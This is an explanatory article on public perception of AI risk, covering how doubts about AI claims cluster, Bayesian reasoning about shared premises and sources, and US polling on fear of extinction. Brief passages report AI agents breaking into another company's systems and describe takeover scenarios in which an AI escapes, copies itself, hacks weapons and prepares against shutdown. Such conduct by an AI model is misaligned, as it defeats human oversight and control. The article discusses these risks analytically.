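# Public perception of AI risk and how scepticism about one claim attaches to others

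## Separate claims about AI and what it means to doubt them

Public perception of AI risk is what people outside the field believe and feel about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do, from a wrong drug in a patient's notes to the extinction of humanity. It is hard to study, partly because the word "AI" has many meanings. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) observe in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that on social media alone it can mean the software that picks posts for a user's feed, a fake account that writes posts, or a subject that people post about. People may also react differently to the same feed, which may excite an investor but alarm a parent.

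People who doubt one claim about AI often seem to doubt others. Someone who thinks that chatbots only imitate reasoning may also think that warnings of extinction are marketing and that AI shares are a bubble. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. When is doubt about one claim a good reason to doubt another? And does doubting one claim lead people to doubt the others, or do they hold these doubts together for some other reason, perhaps because they picked them up from the same newspaper or the same friends?

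### The claims in dispute

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own. Public argument about AI mixes at least eight:

1. AI systems can already do difficult intellectual work.
2. They will go on improving, perhaps very fast.
3. An AI system could escape human control.
4. People will use AI to do serious harm, for example through fraud or cyberattacks.
5. AI destroys jobs, or soon will.
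6. AI already harms people in other ways, such as biased decisions and misinformation.
7. AI companies mean what they say about the power and the dangers of their products.
8. Investors are paying too much for AI shares.

Capability claims are statements about what AI can do, now or later. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Loss of control is the most discussed way this could happen, though deliberate misuse might also cause it. Present harms are the damage that AI already does, or people say it does, including any job losses it has already caused.

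The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, treats most of these questions separately, with chapters on current capabilities, capabilities by 2030, criminal use, reliability, loss of control and the labour market. It leaves open whether progress will stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. A reader can therefore accept everything it reports about present systems and still expect progress to stall. The report leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered, to concentrate on newer risks, so their omission is not evidence against those harms.

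Even "what AI can do now" covers more than one claim. In a February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a system may manage a hard task and fail an easier one, so an admirer and a critic can both give honest examples. These examples also go out of date. The review reported that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and the figure has risen a great deal since.

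Loss of control is another separate claim. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, addressed it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel uses the term to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. It does not predict a severe case, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. It is easy to confuse "nobody has shown that this will happen" with "this will not happen".

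Claims about AI and jobs can also be doubted separately. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no effect on overall employment so far, falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and deep disagreement among economists about the long run. By July 2026, an open letter was calling for action on near-term economic disruption, as reported in the AI safety newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Someone can doubt that AI has eliminated many jobs so far and still sign such a letter. People who share a forecast may also disagree about whether the outcome would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (2025) splits arguments about AI into factual, causal, forecasting and evaluative premises. One of its forecasts is that AI will eliminate many jobs. One of its value judgements is that it is good for people to move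 from worse jobs to better ones, while another is that any change that hurts many people requires emergency planning, even if the average person gains.

Doubts about sincerity and share prices have even less to do with the technology itself. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) raises the question of who benefits from warnings of extinction, and argues that they draw attention and resources away from current problems. The question about motives is fair, but a warning can benefit the company that issues it and still be correct. Whether shares are good value depends on future profits and on the price investors pay today. Internet shares collapsed in the early 2000s, but the internet went on to change shopping, news and much else. An investor who expects AI to transform medicine might still sell AI shares because they think competition will pass most of the gains to customers.

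### Unreliable, and for that reason dangerous

A doctor might think AI is dangerous in a hospital because it is unreliable. This doctor doubts a claim about what AI can do and, because of that doubt, believes a claim about the harm it can cause.

The doctor has evidence to point to. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, Ontario's Auditor General (2026) examined how the province chose "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and write the medical notes. The purchasing agency gave every vendor the same two simulated consultations. Of the 20 systems it approved, 9 invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score. Because the consultations were simulated, the results show a way patients could be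 harmed but do not count actual injuries.

Showing that an AI system is unreliable does not establish that it is dangerous either, since danger depends on the alternative. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on cases that general physicians had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In most of the severe errors, the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. In a randomised trial with 101 physicians, the same team found that those with AI help did better than those with conventional resources alone. Two doctors could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to use the software on the ward, if one compares it with a specialist and the other with a long wait for one.

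A person can just as coherently be deeply impressed by AI and fear it because it is so capable. Doubt about what AI can do will therefore reduce some worries and increase others, so nobody can infer a person's view of the danger from their view of the technology.

### Doubt, dislike, distrust and low priority

Suppose four people are unmoved by a headline warning that AI could cause human extinction. The first thinks the claim is false. The second dislikes AI because they have seen too many ugly AI-generated images, and has never considered whether it could cause extinction. The third distrusts the company that gave the warning and would want to hear it from someone else. The fourth believes the warning but is more worried about paying rent.

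Scepticism is doubt about a claim, so only the person who thinks the headline false is strictly a sceptic. For the fourth person, who has rent to pay, the danger has low salience, meaning that it matters less to them than other issues. Better evidence of the danger might change the sceptic's mind, but it would not affect the fourth person, who already accepts that the danger is real.

Critics of AI combine different doubts about it. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* is an essay by a self-described sceptic, written in reply to the journalist Casey Newton, who had sorted critics into one camp that thinks AI "fake" and another that thinks it dangerous. The essay describes many more groups than two. Some cognitive scientists doubt that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) reason well, yet many of them expect artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth,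 to arrive by other means. Researchers around Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR regard AI as powerful and distrust the companies that build it. According to the essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor like AI and doubt that it will kill everyone. Only a group of commentators hostile to Silicon Valley comes close to combining dislike, distrust and disbelief. This is one insider's sketch, and the author chose the groups and their members, so it shows that these combinations exist but not how common each one is.

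### Frames, bundles and spillover

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects and so suggests what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do. A story about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice can present it as a faulty product, which points to the manufacturer and to lawsuits, or as a machine slipping out of control, which points to halting development. Scholars have no single agreed definition, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*, but this one follows Entman (1993), whose *Framing* lists four things that a frame may do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. (Entman also uses the word "salience", for how noticeable a text makes a piece of information, which is a different thing from how much a reader cares about the issue.)

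Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described the same outcome as 400 people dying, 22% did.

Bundling is presenting or treating separate claims as one package, to be accepted or rejected together. A columnist bundles, for example, when an article treats "AI cannot think", "AI shares are a bubble" and "the extinction talk is marketing" as one opinion. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) comes close to this by arguing that claims of existential risk lack empirical support, that the real danger lies in surveillance capitalism (roughly, profit from personal data) and concentrated power, and that the talk of extinction distracts people from both these dangers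 and an AI bubble. A reader might well accept only the claim about the bubble. People who warn of existential risk bundle claims too. As the same paper summarises it, one rival view is that superhuman AI is likely by 2027 and that catastrophic risk is imminent, which combines a forecast about capability with one about harm.

Spillover occurs when a change in belief or attitude about one thing causes a change about another. For example, a lawyer might learn that one company's chatbot invented a court case and, as a result, trust a different company's medical software less. Bundling is something that speakers and writers do, though listeners can do it too, and it need not cause any spillover in the audience.

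### Opinions that go together and opinions that move together

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) used the word "constraint" for whatever binds a person's opinions together, and gave it two meanings. Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others at a given moment. It is high if a pollster who knows only that someone thinks chatbots cannot reason can usually guess that they also dismiss existential risk. Dynamic constraint is how far changing one opinion changes the others. It is high if a demonstration that convinces them that chatbots can reason also leads them, without further argument, to take existential risk more seriously.

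People who doubt one claim about AI may be more likely to doubt another even if neither doubt leads to the other. In an invented example, half of 1,000 people distrust technology companies. Among those 500, 80% doubt that AI will keep improving fast and 80% doubt that it could escape human control. Among the other 500, 20% doubt each claim. Within each half, people who doubt one claim are no more likely to doubt the other, but across all 1,000 they are.

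Across the two halves, 500 people doubt fast improvement (400 from the distrustful half and 100 from the other), and 340 of them, or 68%, also doubt loss of control. Of the 500 who accept fast improvement, only 160, or 32%, doubt loss of control. In a survey, doubters of one claim would be more than twice as likely to doubt the other. Yet if somebody persuaded all 1,000 that AI will improve fast, without changing their trust in companies, the same number would doubt loss of control, because distrust produced both doubts and neither doubt caused the other.

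Converse compared some of the links between political opinions to a spurious correlation, in which two things go together because both depend on a third. He thought social life did more to hold opinions together than psychology did, and psychology more than logic. A few people work out which ideas belong together, and everyone else receives them in "packages" that come to look natural. These packages can change. Converse's readers saw the American temperance movement as a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

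The public also does not always accept a set of positions as a whole. *Religious Belief and Attitude Constraint* (1990) looked at American religious groups when the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian organisation, and the Catholic bishops were each presenting their positions on very different issues as a coherent whole. No religious group was highly consistent across those issues.

Opinions show dynamic constraint when a change in one causes a change in another. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) sets out three conditions for testing this. The first opinion must really change, the change must be large enough for its effects to be visible, and its cause must bear on that opinion only. News events usually fail the third condition. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, bears on both what AI can do and whether people can control it, so a reader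 might change both opinions that day without either one affecting the other. Researchers can instead run experiments, in which they give randomly chosen people information about one topic and then ask about a second. If only the first opinion changes, dynamic constraint is absent. If both change, the result is harder to interpret, because the information may have affected each directly.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether scepticism about one claim attaches to others. Probability theory shows when doubt about one claim should extend to another. Opinion surveys show which beliefs go together, and controlled experiments test whether changing one belief changes another. Studies of news content show which claims journalists present together, but not how readers interpret them. Case histories follow particular disputes and communities over years, but the events can't be repeated. The evidence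 conflicts. Commentators say that doubt spreads easily, while experiments on political opinions find almost no spread and experiments on AI failures find a good deal.

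## When doubting one claim is a reason to doubt another

Doubt about claim A is a reason to doubt claim B if B is less likely when A is false than when A is true. If B is equally likely either way, doubt about A should not change how likely B seems. If B is more likely when A is false, doubt about A is a reason to believe B.

Elementary probability also gives the size of the effect. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B supposing that A is true. Then:

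P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

When someone's confidence in A changes, their confidence in B should change by that amount multiplied by P(B | A) − P(B | not A). This assumes that whatever changed their mind about A affects their confidence in B only through A, which Coppock and Green also require of an experiment.

Doubting one claim about AI can be a reason to doubt another if both rest on the same premise, or if people have only one source's word for both. Often two claims have nothing in common except that they are about AI.

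### A shared premise

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.6 probability that AI will become very capable, then lowers this to 0.3 after a run of disappointing products. The reader also thinks that AI would take over with probability 0.1 if it became very capable, and could not do so otherwise. Their probability of a takeover should fall from 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

Like the doctor who thinks AI is dangerous because it is unreliable, the same reader worries that people will rely on it too much. They put the probability of serious harm from overreliance at 0.3 if AI becomes very capable and 0.6 if it does not. When the disappointment lowers their probability of very capable AI from 0.6 to 0.3, their overall probability of this harm should rise from 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42 to 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51, even though the other danger becomes half as likely. All these inputs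 are invented, and a reader who thinks people only rely on AI when it works well could lower both probabilities.

The link is much weaker in the other direction. If the reader became certain that AI will never take over, their belief in high capability should fall only from 0.60 to 0.57, because they already thought a very capable AI had a 90% chance of leaving humanity in charge. "AI won't kill us all" is therefore a poor reason to think that AI won't become very capable.

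The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The project's data, in the institute's *adversarial-collab*, include each person's conditional forecasts, meaning what they would believe if a disputed point turned out one way or the other. Two people who disagree about extinction can use such forecasts to find out which discovery would bring their views closer together.

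Doubting a claim about AI can also be a reason to doubt claims on other subjects that share a premise with it. Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many of them support this by citing existential risks, among which they see AI as the leading one this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that weaknesses in the case for AI risk may therefore weaken the case for longtermism, and make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. The effect depends on how much of the case for longtermism rests on AI, so it is smaller for a longtermist who worries mainly about pandemics.

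### A shared source

A blogger writes that an AI company has 50 million paying customers and, in another post, that an AI system broke into a hospital's computers. Suppose that each claim affects the probability of the other only through what it shows about the blogger's reliability. A reader thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the blogger is reliable. If the blogger is reliable, 90% of their claims are true, and if not, 20% are. The reader should give the break-in a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

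Then the company publishes its accounts, and the customer figure proves false. A reliable blogger makes a false claim 10% of the time and an unreliable one 80% of the time, so the probability of a false claim was 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. The case where the blogger is reliable contributes only 0.07 of this, so the probability that the blogger is reliable falls to 0.07 / 0.31 = 0.23. The probability of the break-in then falls to 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36. The reader is right to believe the break-in story about half as much as before, even though they have learned nothing new about the hospital.

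Now suppose the police, without relying on the blogger, have also issued a statement that they would be ten times as likely to issue if the break-in happened as if it did not. This multiplies the odds of a break-in by ten. Before the blogger's mistake came to light, the odds were about 2.2 to 1, which becomes 22 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. Afterwards they were about 0.56 to 1, which becomes 5.6 to 1, or 0.85. Without the police statement, the mistake nearly halved the reader's belief, but with it the drop is only 11 percentage points. These inputs are invented too, but in general, the more independent evidence a claim has, the less its probability falls when one of its sources loses credibility. If the police had relied only on the blog, their statement would have added no evidence.

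People sometimes reason roughly like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues gave online participants pairs of claims from the same person. For example, a nurse named Michael recommended either valium or plenty of fluids for a severe cough, then said that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Nobody told participants that the valium advice was wrong, but those who had read an implausible first claim rated the next one 0.64 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who had read a plausible one.

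Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, found less carry-over. They showed 724 British participants a fictional newspaper's headline about a tax policy, along with neutral experts' findings. The less the findings supported the headline, the more biased and the less expert participants thought the newspaper was. But the findings had no significant effect on how much participants believed the newspaper's next headline, about crime. The result was also statistically compatible with the modest effect the researchers had predicted, so it is weak evidence that doubt about one headline doesn't spread to the next.

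### Nothing in common but the topic

Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, describe two closed boxes with a coin in each. Ann, an expert on box 1, reports that its coin is tails up, and Bob, an expert on box 2, reports the same about the coin in his box. Then Charles, who is more reliable than either of them, reports that the coin in box 1 is heads up. Ann was wrong, but this is no reason to doubt Bob unless there is some connection between the coins or between the reports, beyond the fact that both reports are about coins in boxes.

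Doubting one claim about AI is often no reason to doubt another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats a takeover by AI separately from accidents and misuse. Its example of misuse is a drug-design AI system that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Someone convinced that AI will never have goals of its own might dismiss the danger of a takeover, but the danger of misuse would remain, because a terrorist could use chemistry software that has no goals.

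### "The company gains from saying it, so it is false"

Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that a source's reliability is part of what makes an argument strong or weak. This view is more sensible than the one traditionally found in critical-thinking textbooks, which treat an attack on the speaker as a fallacy. A company's interest in a claim is therefore a reason to give the company's word less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

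In Young and de‐Wit's model, an impartial expert reports the truth, while a completely biased source supports its own side whether or not the claim is true. What the biased source says therefore carries no information, and listeners should not change their beliefs because of it. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) treats witnesses in court the same way, with testimony from a discredited source having little or no effect on belief in the hypothesis.

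Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model could help people build a weapon, and then the company that made it warns that it could. If the company would have issued the warning as advertising whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 30%. If the company was 80% likely to issue the warning if it was true and 40% likely if it was false, the probability rises to 46%, even if the warning also serves as advertising. The probability should fall below 30% only if the company is more likely to issue the warning when it is false than when it is true.

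Some sources do give people reason to doubt a claim by asserting it. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one car over another is taken as a sign that the other is better. In their experiments, when a claim came from an unreliable source (the valium advice, for instance, from "a drug addict"), participants' belief in it fell by about 0.7 points out of 10 in one experiment and 1.7 in another. People seem to move easily from distrusting a source to thinking its claim is false. There is a reason to do so with the car dealer, who may be keenest to get rid of the worst car. A critic of an AI company needs a comparable reason to treat its claims as false, beyond the fact that the company makes money.

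A source can also be more persuasive because of its bias. Young and de‐Wit found that people gave more weight to a claim when it went against the speaker's known leaning, as when a supporter of the opposition praised a government policy. It is unclear whether this makes AI companies' warnings more or less persuasive, because a warning may impress investors but may also frighten customers and invite regulation. Critics and companies dispute which matters more.

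Two people can therefore hear the same warning and reasonably react in different ways. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that people who start with different views of a source's reliability can move further apart on the same evidence, even if their opinion of the claim itself does not distort how they read it. These two people would have less to argue about if the company published a test anyone could repeat, because they would no longer have to take its word for the result.

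### "A forecast failed, so the danger is unreal"

A failed forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster somewhat less, as the false customer figure was with the blogger. But forecasts about AI can also fail by predicting too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines predictions that 169 people made in 2022, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy. Of their questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially, and that language models scored much higher than they expected on tests such as MATH and MMLU. It is therefore a mistake to treat these failures as a sign of hype.

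In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each machine designing a better one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that sixty years without such an explosion requires "a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe".

The lack of an explosion so far is a reason to update, but perhaps only slightly. Someone who gives Good's idea a probability of 0.5, and thinks there was a 95% chance of seeing no explosion by now even if Good was right, should lower their belief only to 0.49. If they think the chance was 20%, they should lower it to 0.17. The 95% figure seems closer for most of those sixty years, because Good's explosion needs a machine that designs machines better than people do, and nobody had one in 1975 or 2005. The paper's evidence from 2023 to 2025 counts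 for more. The paper argues that people, not AI systems, came up with every major advance in design in that period, and that performance improved smoothly as developers used more computing power, with no sudden acceleration. That is a fair reason to doubt that an explosion was under way when the paper appeared in November 2025, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one could happen later.

A false prediction also does not show which part of the reasoning was wrong. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* makes this point about models in general, noting that science requires rejecting a model that makes false predictions but does not provide a way to repair it. For example, someone who forecast a catastrophe by 2025 may have been right about the danger but wrong about the date.

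*Why They Disagree* reconstructs the dispute between the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that AI could plausibly kill everyone. It traces their disagreement to whether the arguments for existential risk can be tested and whether they contradict themselves. Andreessen holds that they cannot be tested. Yudkowsky answers with a specific scenario, in which an AI improves itself and escapes by exploiting weaknesses in both computers and people. If Andreessen is right, no failed forecast can count against the danger, so critics cannot consistently call the claim both untestable and refuted.

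### Popular arguments against existential risk

Swoboda and colleagues take three arguments that critics often make in the media, set each out as premises and a conclusion, and test whether it works.

The best-known argument is that existential risk is a distraction. In one version, talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer the public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

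A real danger can also distract people from other problems, so the distraction doesn't bear on whether the danger is real. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, made two separate points in a 2024 interview. She called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and she said that the focus on it takes attention away from more important things. If she is right about the probability, the attention is probably wasted, but the loss of attention to other things is not evidence that the probability is low.

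Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported as a claim about attention. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent extinction.

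One of these authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. By the reasoning above, that is a reason to check the argument rather than trust it, and the argument has a gap. Newsom's bills show that politicians acted on present harms in 2024, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* also describes a distraction that could happen even if present harms got more attention than before, in which the biggest firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape competition and privacy law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts an experiment as evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make individuals care less about present harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect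 institutions, funding and regulation.

According to the more modest argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, reckless use or weak regulation. Those failings are worth reducing anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying a takeover by superintelligent AI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study a takeover to know which failings matter most. They also suggest that several research teams could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call that a failing too, but then every technological accident comes down to human failings, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Like the distraction argument, this one is about where to spend effort, and someone could accept it and still think the danger considerable.

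The third argument does bear on the probability. The argument is that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligent AI could destroy it, and could stop at any of them. People would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give the system access to weapons and lose the ability to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In the takeover example above, accepting this argument would lower the 0.1 for a takeover given high capability but wouldn't change the 0.6 for high capability.

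The chance of failing at every checkpoint depends on whether the failures are independent. If there were five checkpoints and people had an even chance of failing at each, they would fail at all five only about 3% of the time if the failures were independent. But if the failures shared a cause, such as competition between companies, the probability could be as high as 50%. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help at all, because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, copy itself and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. This almost follows from the definition of superintelligence, but it is less convincing for a system only somewhat cleverer than people. They see more hope in not building a superintelligence, provided that people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. They point out that no leading AI company joined the pause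 proposed in 2023. That is a bad sign for reaching agreement, but it is one refusal, from a time when the danger was easier to dismiss.

Grace (2022) raises stronger objections than these three in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which breaks the case for existential risk into steps and looks for weaknesses in them. The first step is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be "goal-directed", partly because such systems would be valuable and partly because training may produce them by accident. A reader who rejects that step should think a takeover less likely, but has no reason to change their mind about chemical weapons, medical errors or the price of AI shares.

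## How many people fear AI, and how question wording changes the answer

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, however pollsters ask the question. The share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity depends far more on how pollsters ask, ranging from 16% to 73% in surveys from 2025 and 2026.

### The general mood

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, all of which recruited people at random. In one of them, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Strong feelings are mostly negative too. In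 an Ipsos survey from October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Offering a middle answer changes the balance considerably. Gallup and Bentley University offered one in May, and Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults thought AI does more harm than good, while only 9% thought it does more good than harm. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked 1,397 adults a similar question about their day-to-day lives, without a middle answer, and 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The two questions aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that many people with mixed feelings say AI does more good if they have to choose. Pew's respondents came out against AI by more than five to one, compared with less than two to one in Quinnipiac's poll.

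Many people are both worried and hopeful. In the same March poll, according to Texas Scorecard (2026), 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people were both. Pew's question doesn't measure how strong these feelings are, because someone terrified and thrilled gives the same answer as someone slightly uneasy and slightly curious.

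Letting people say they are unsure seems to matter less. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults (sample size from The Next Web, 2026) whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, and 16% were not sure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a later AP-NORC poll in which 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, which leaves almost nobody undecided. If opinion changed little between the two polls, most people who would have said "not sure" chose "about right" or "too slow" instead.

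Polls about AI's effect on jobs get similar results however the question is worded. Pew found in June that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Quinnipiac found in March that 70% expect a decrease in job opportunities, and Gallup put the figure at nearly 80% for the next decade. Far fewer, 30%, feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Pew's September 2026 report on 37 countries also found that more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth.

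### Concern about human survival

The highest recent figure for fear of extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% in the headline combines the first two groups.

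Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk. They probably do, but they may think it is tiny. The words "could potentially" cover even very unlikely outcomes, and a parent can be very concerned about a house fire without expecting one. The question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten anyone's survival. When the same pollster asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. So some of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists with chemistry software rather than a machine that escapes control.

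A headline figure also depends on which answers the pollster adds together. On 13–15 September, Public First asked 2,064 adults online, on behalf of *Politico*, about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. The majority in the headline is the total of all three groups, 63%. Without the people who answered "moderate", the figure is 37%.

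Two other polls that month asked about danger in more general terms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such harm could range from an AI agent emptying somebody's bank account to human extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, reports that the share who call AI's risks very serious ranged from 29% of Republicans to 53% of Democrats. Some people who gave that answer may have been thinking only of fraud and lost jobs.

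### "Concerned", "likely" and the order of questions

Fewer people say that extinction is likely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said so between 29 May and 3 June 2026, although only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The difference between "likely" and "concerned" might explain the gap between 27% and 73%.

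In April 2023, YouGov asked one sample of 1,000 adult citizens both how concerned they were about AI ending the human race and how likely they thought it was. It found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. These results were close, so something other than the choice between asking about concern and asking about likelihood probably explains much of the gap in 2026. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could threaten human survival, while Jain's voters had to judge whether humanity would go extinct. Quinnipiac also asked in September, after a summer of news about rogue AI agents.

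People can think a danger is likely without being concerned about it. In the 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some religious people expect the end of the world and are at peace with it.

YouGov ran that poll partly to answer critics of an earlier one. In the earlier poll, 20,810 adults first answered questions about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in its development. The question about a pause mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened people before they reached the question on extinction. In the new poll, YouGov left out the question about intelligence, put the one about a pause after the one on extinction, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes and let people say that extinction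 by AI was impossible. Ten per cent said so, but the share who were concerned was again 46%. YouGov changed several things at once, so some effects might have cancelled out, but the result counts against the idea that leading questions had produced most of the concern.

Naming a cause seems to matter more. Early in the new poll, before any cause had been mentioned, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war fears extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it. A named danger is easier to picture, so people will probably express more concern when a question names AI than when it asks about extinction in general.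 In the same poll, 25% were concerned about an alien invasion.

In 2023, YouGov split a sample into thirds and asked each a differently worded question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and 60% when it also cited their critics. With only about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance. The question that cited only the technology leaders had got 69% support in an earlier poll, shortly after they published their letter. Either the date or the surrounding questions made more difference than the wording did.

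The answers a poll offers can matter too. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", while 31% wanted it to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a slowdown if the poll offered one.

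### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked public awareness of AI risk since December 2022. In its main question, which does not mention AI, it asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts everyone who names AI, including those who write "robots" or "computers" but not those who write only "technology". In its latest survey, done after the summer of 2026, 34% of 300 American adults named AI.

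That is less than half of Quinnipiac's 73%. In April 2023, YouGov found 46%, nearly four times the Observatory's 12%. These gaps exist partly because people don't always think of something they would worry about if a pollster brought it up.

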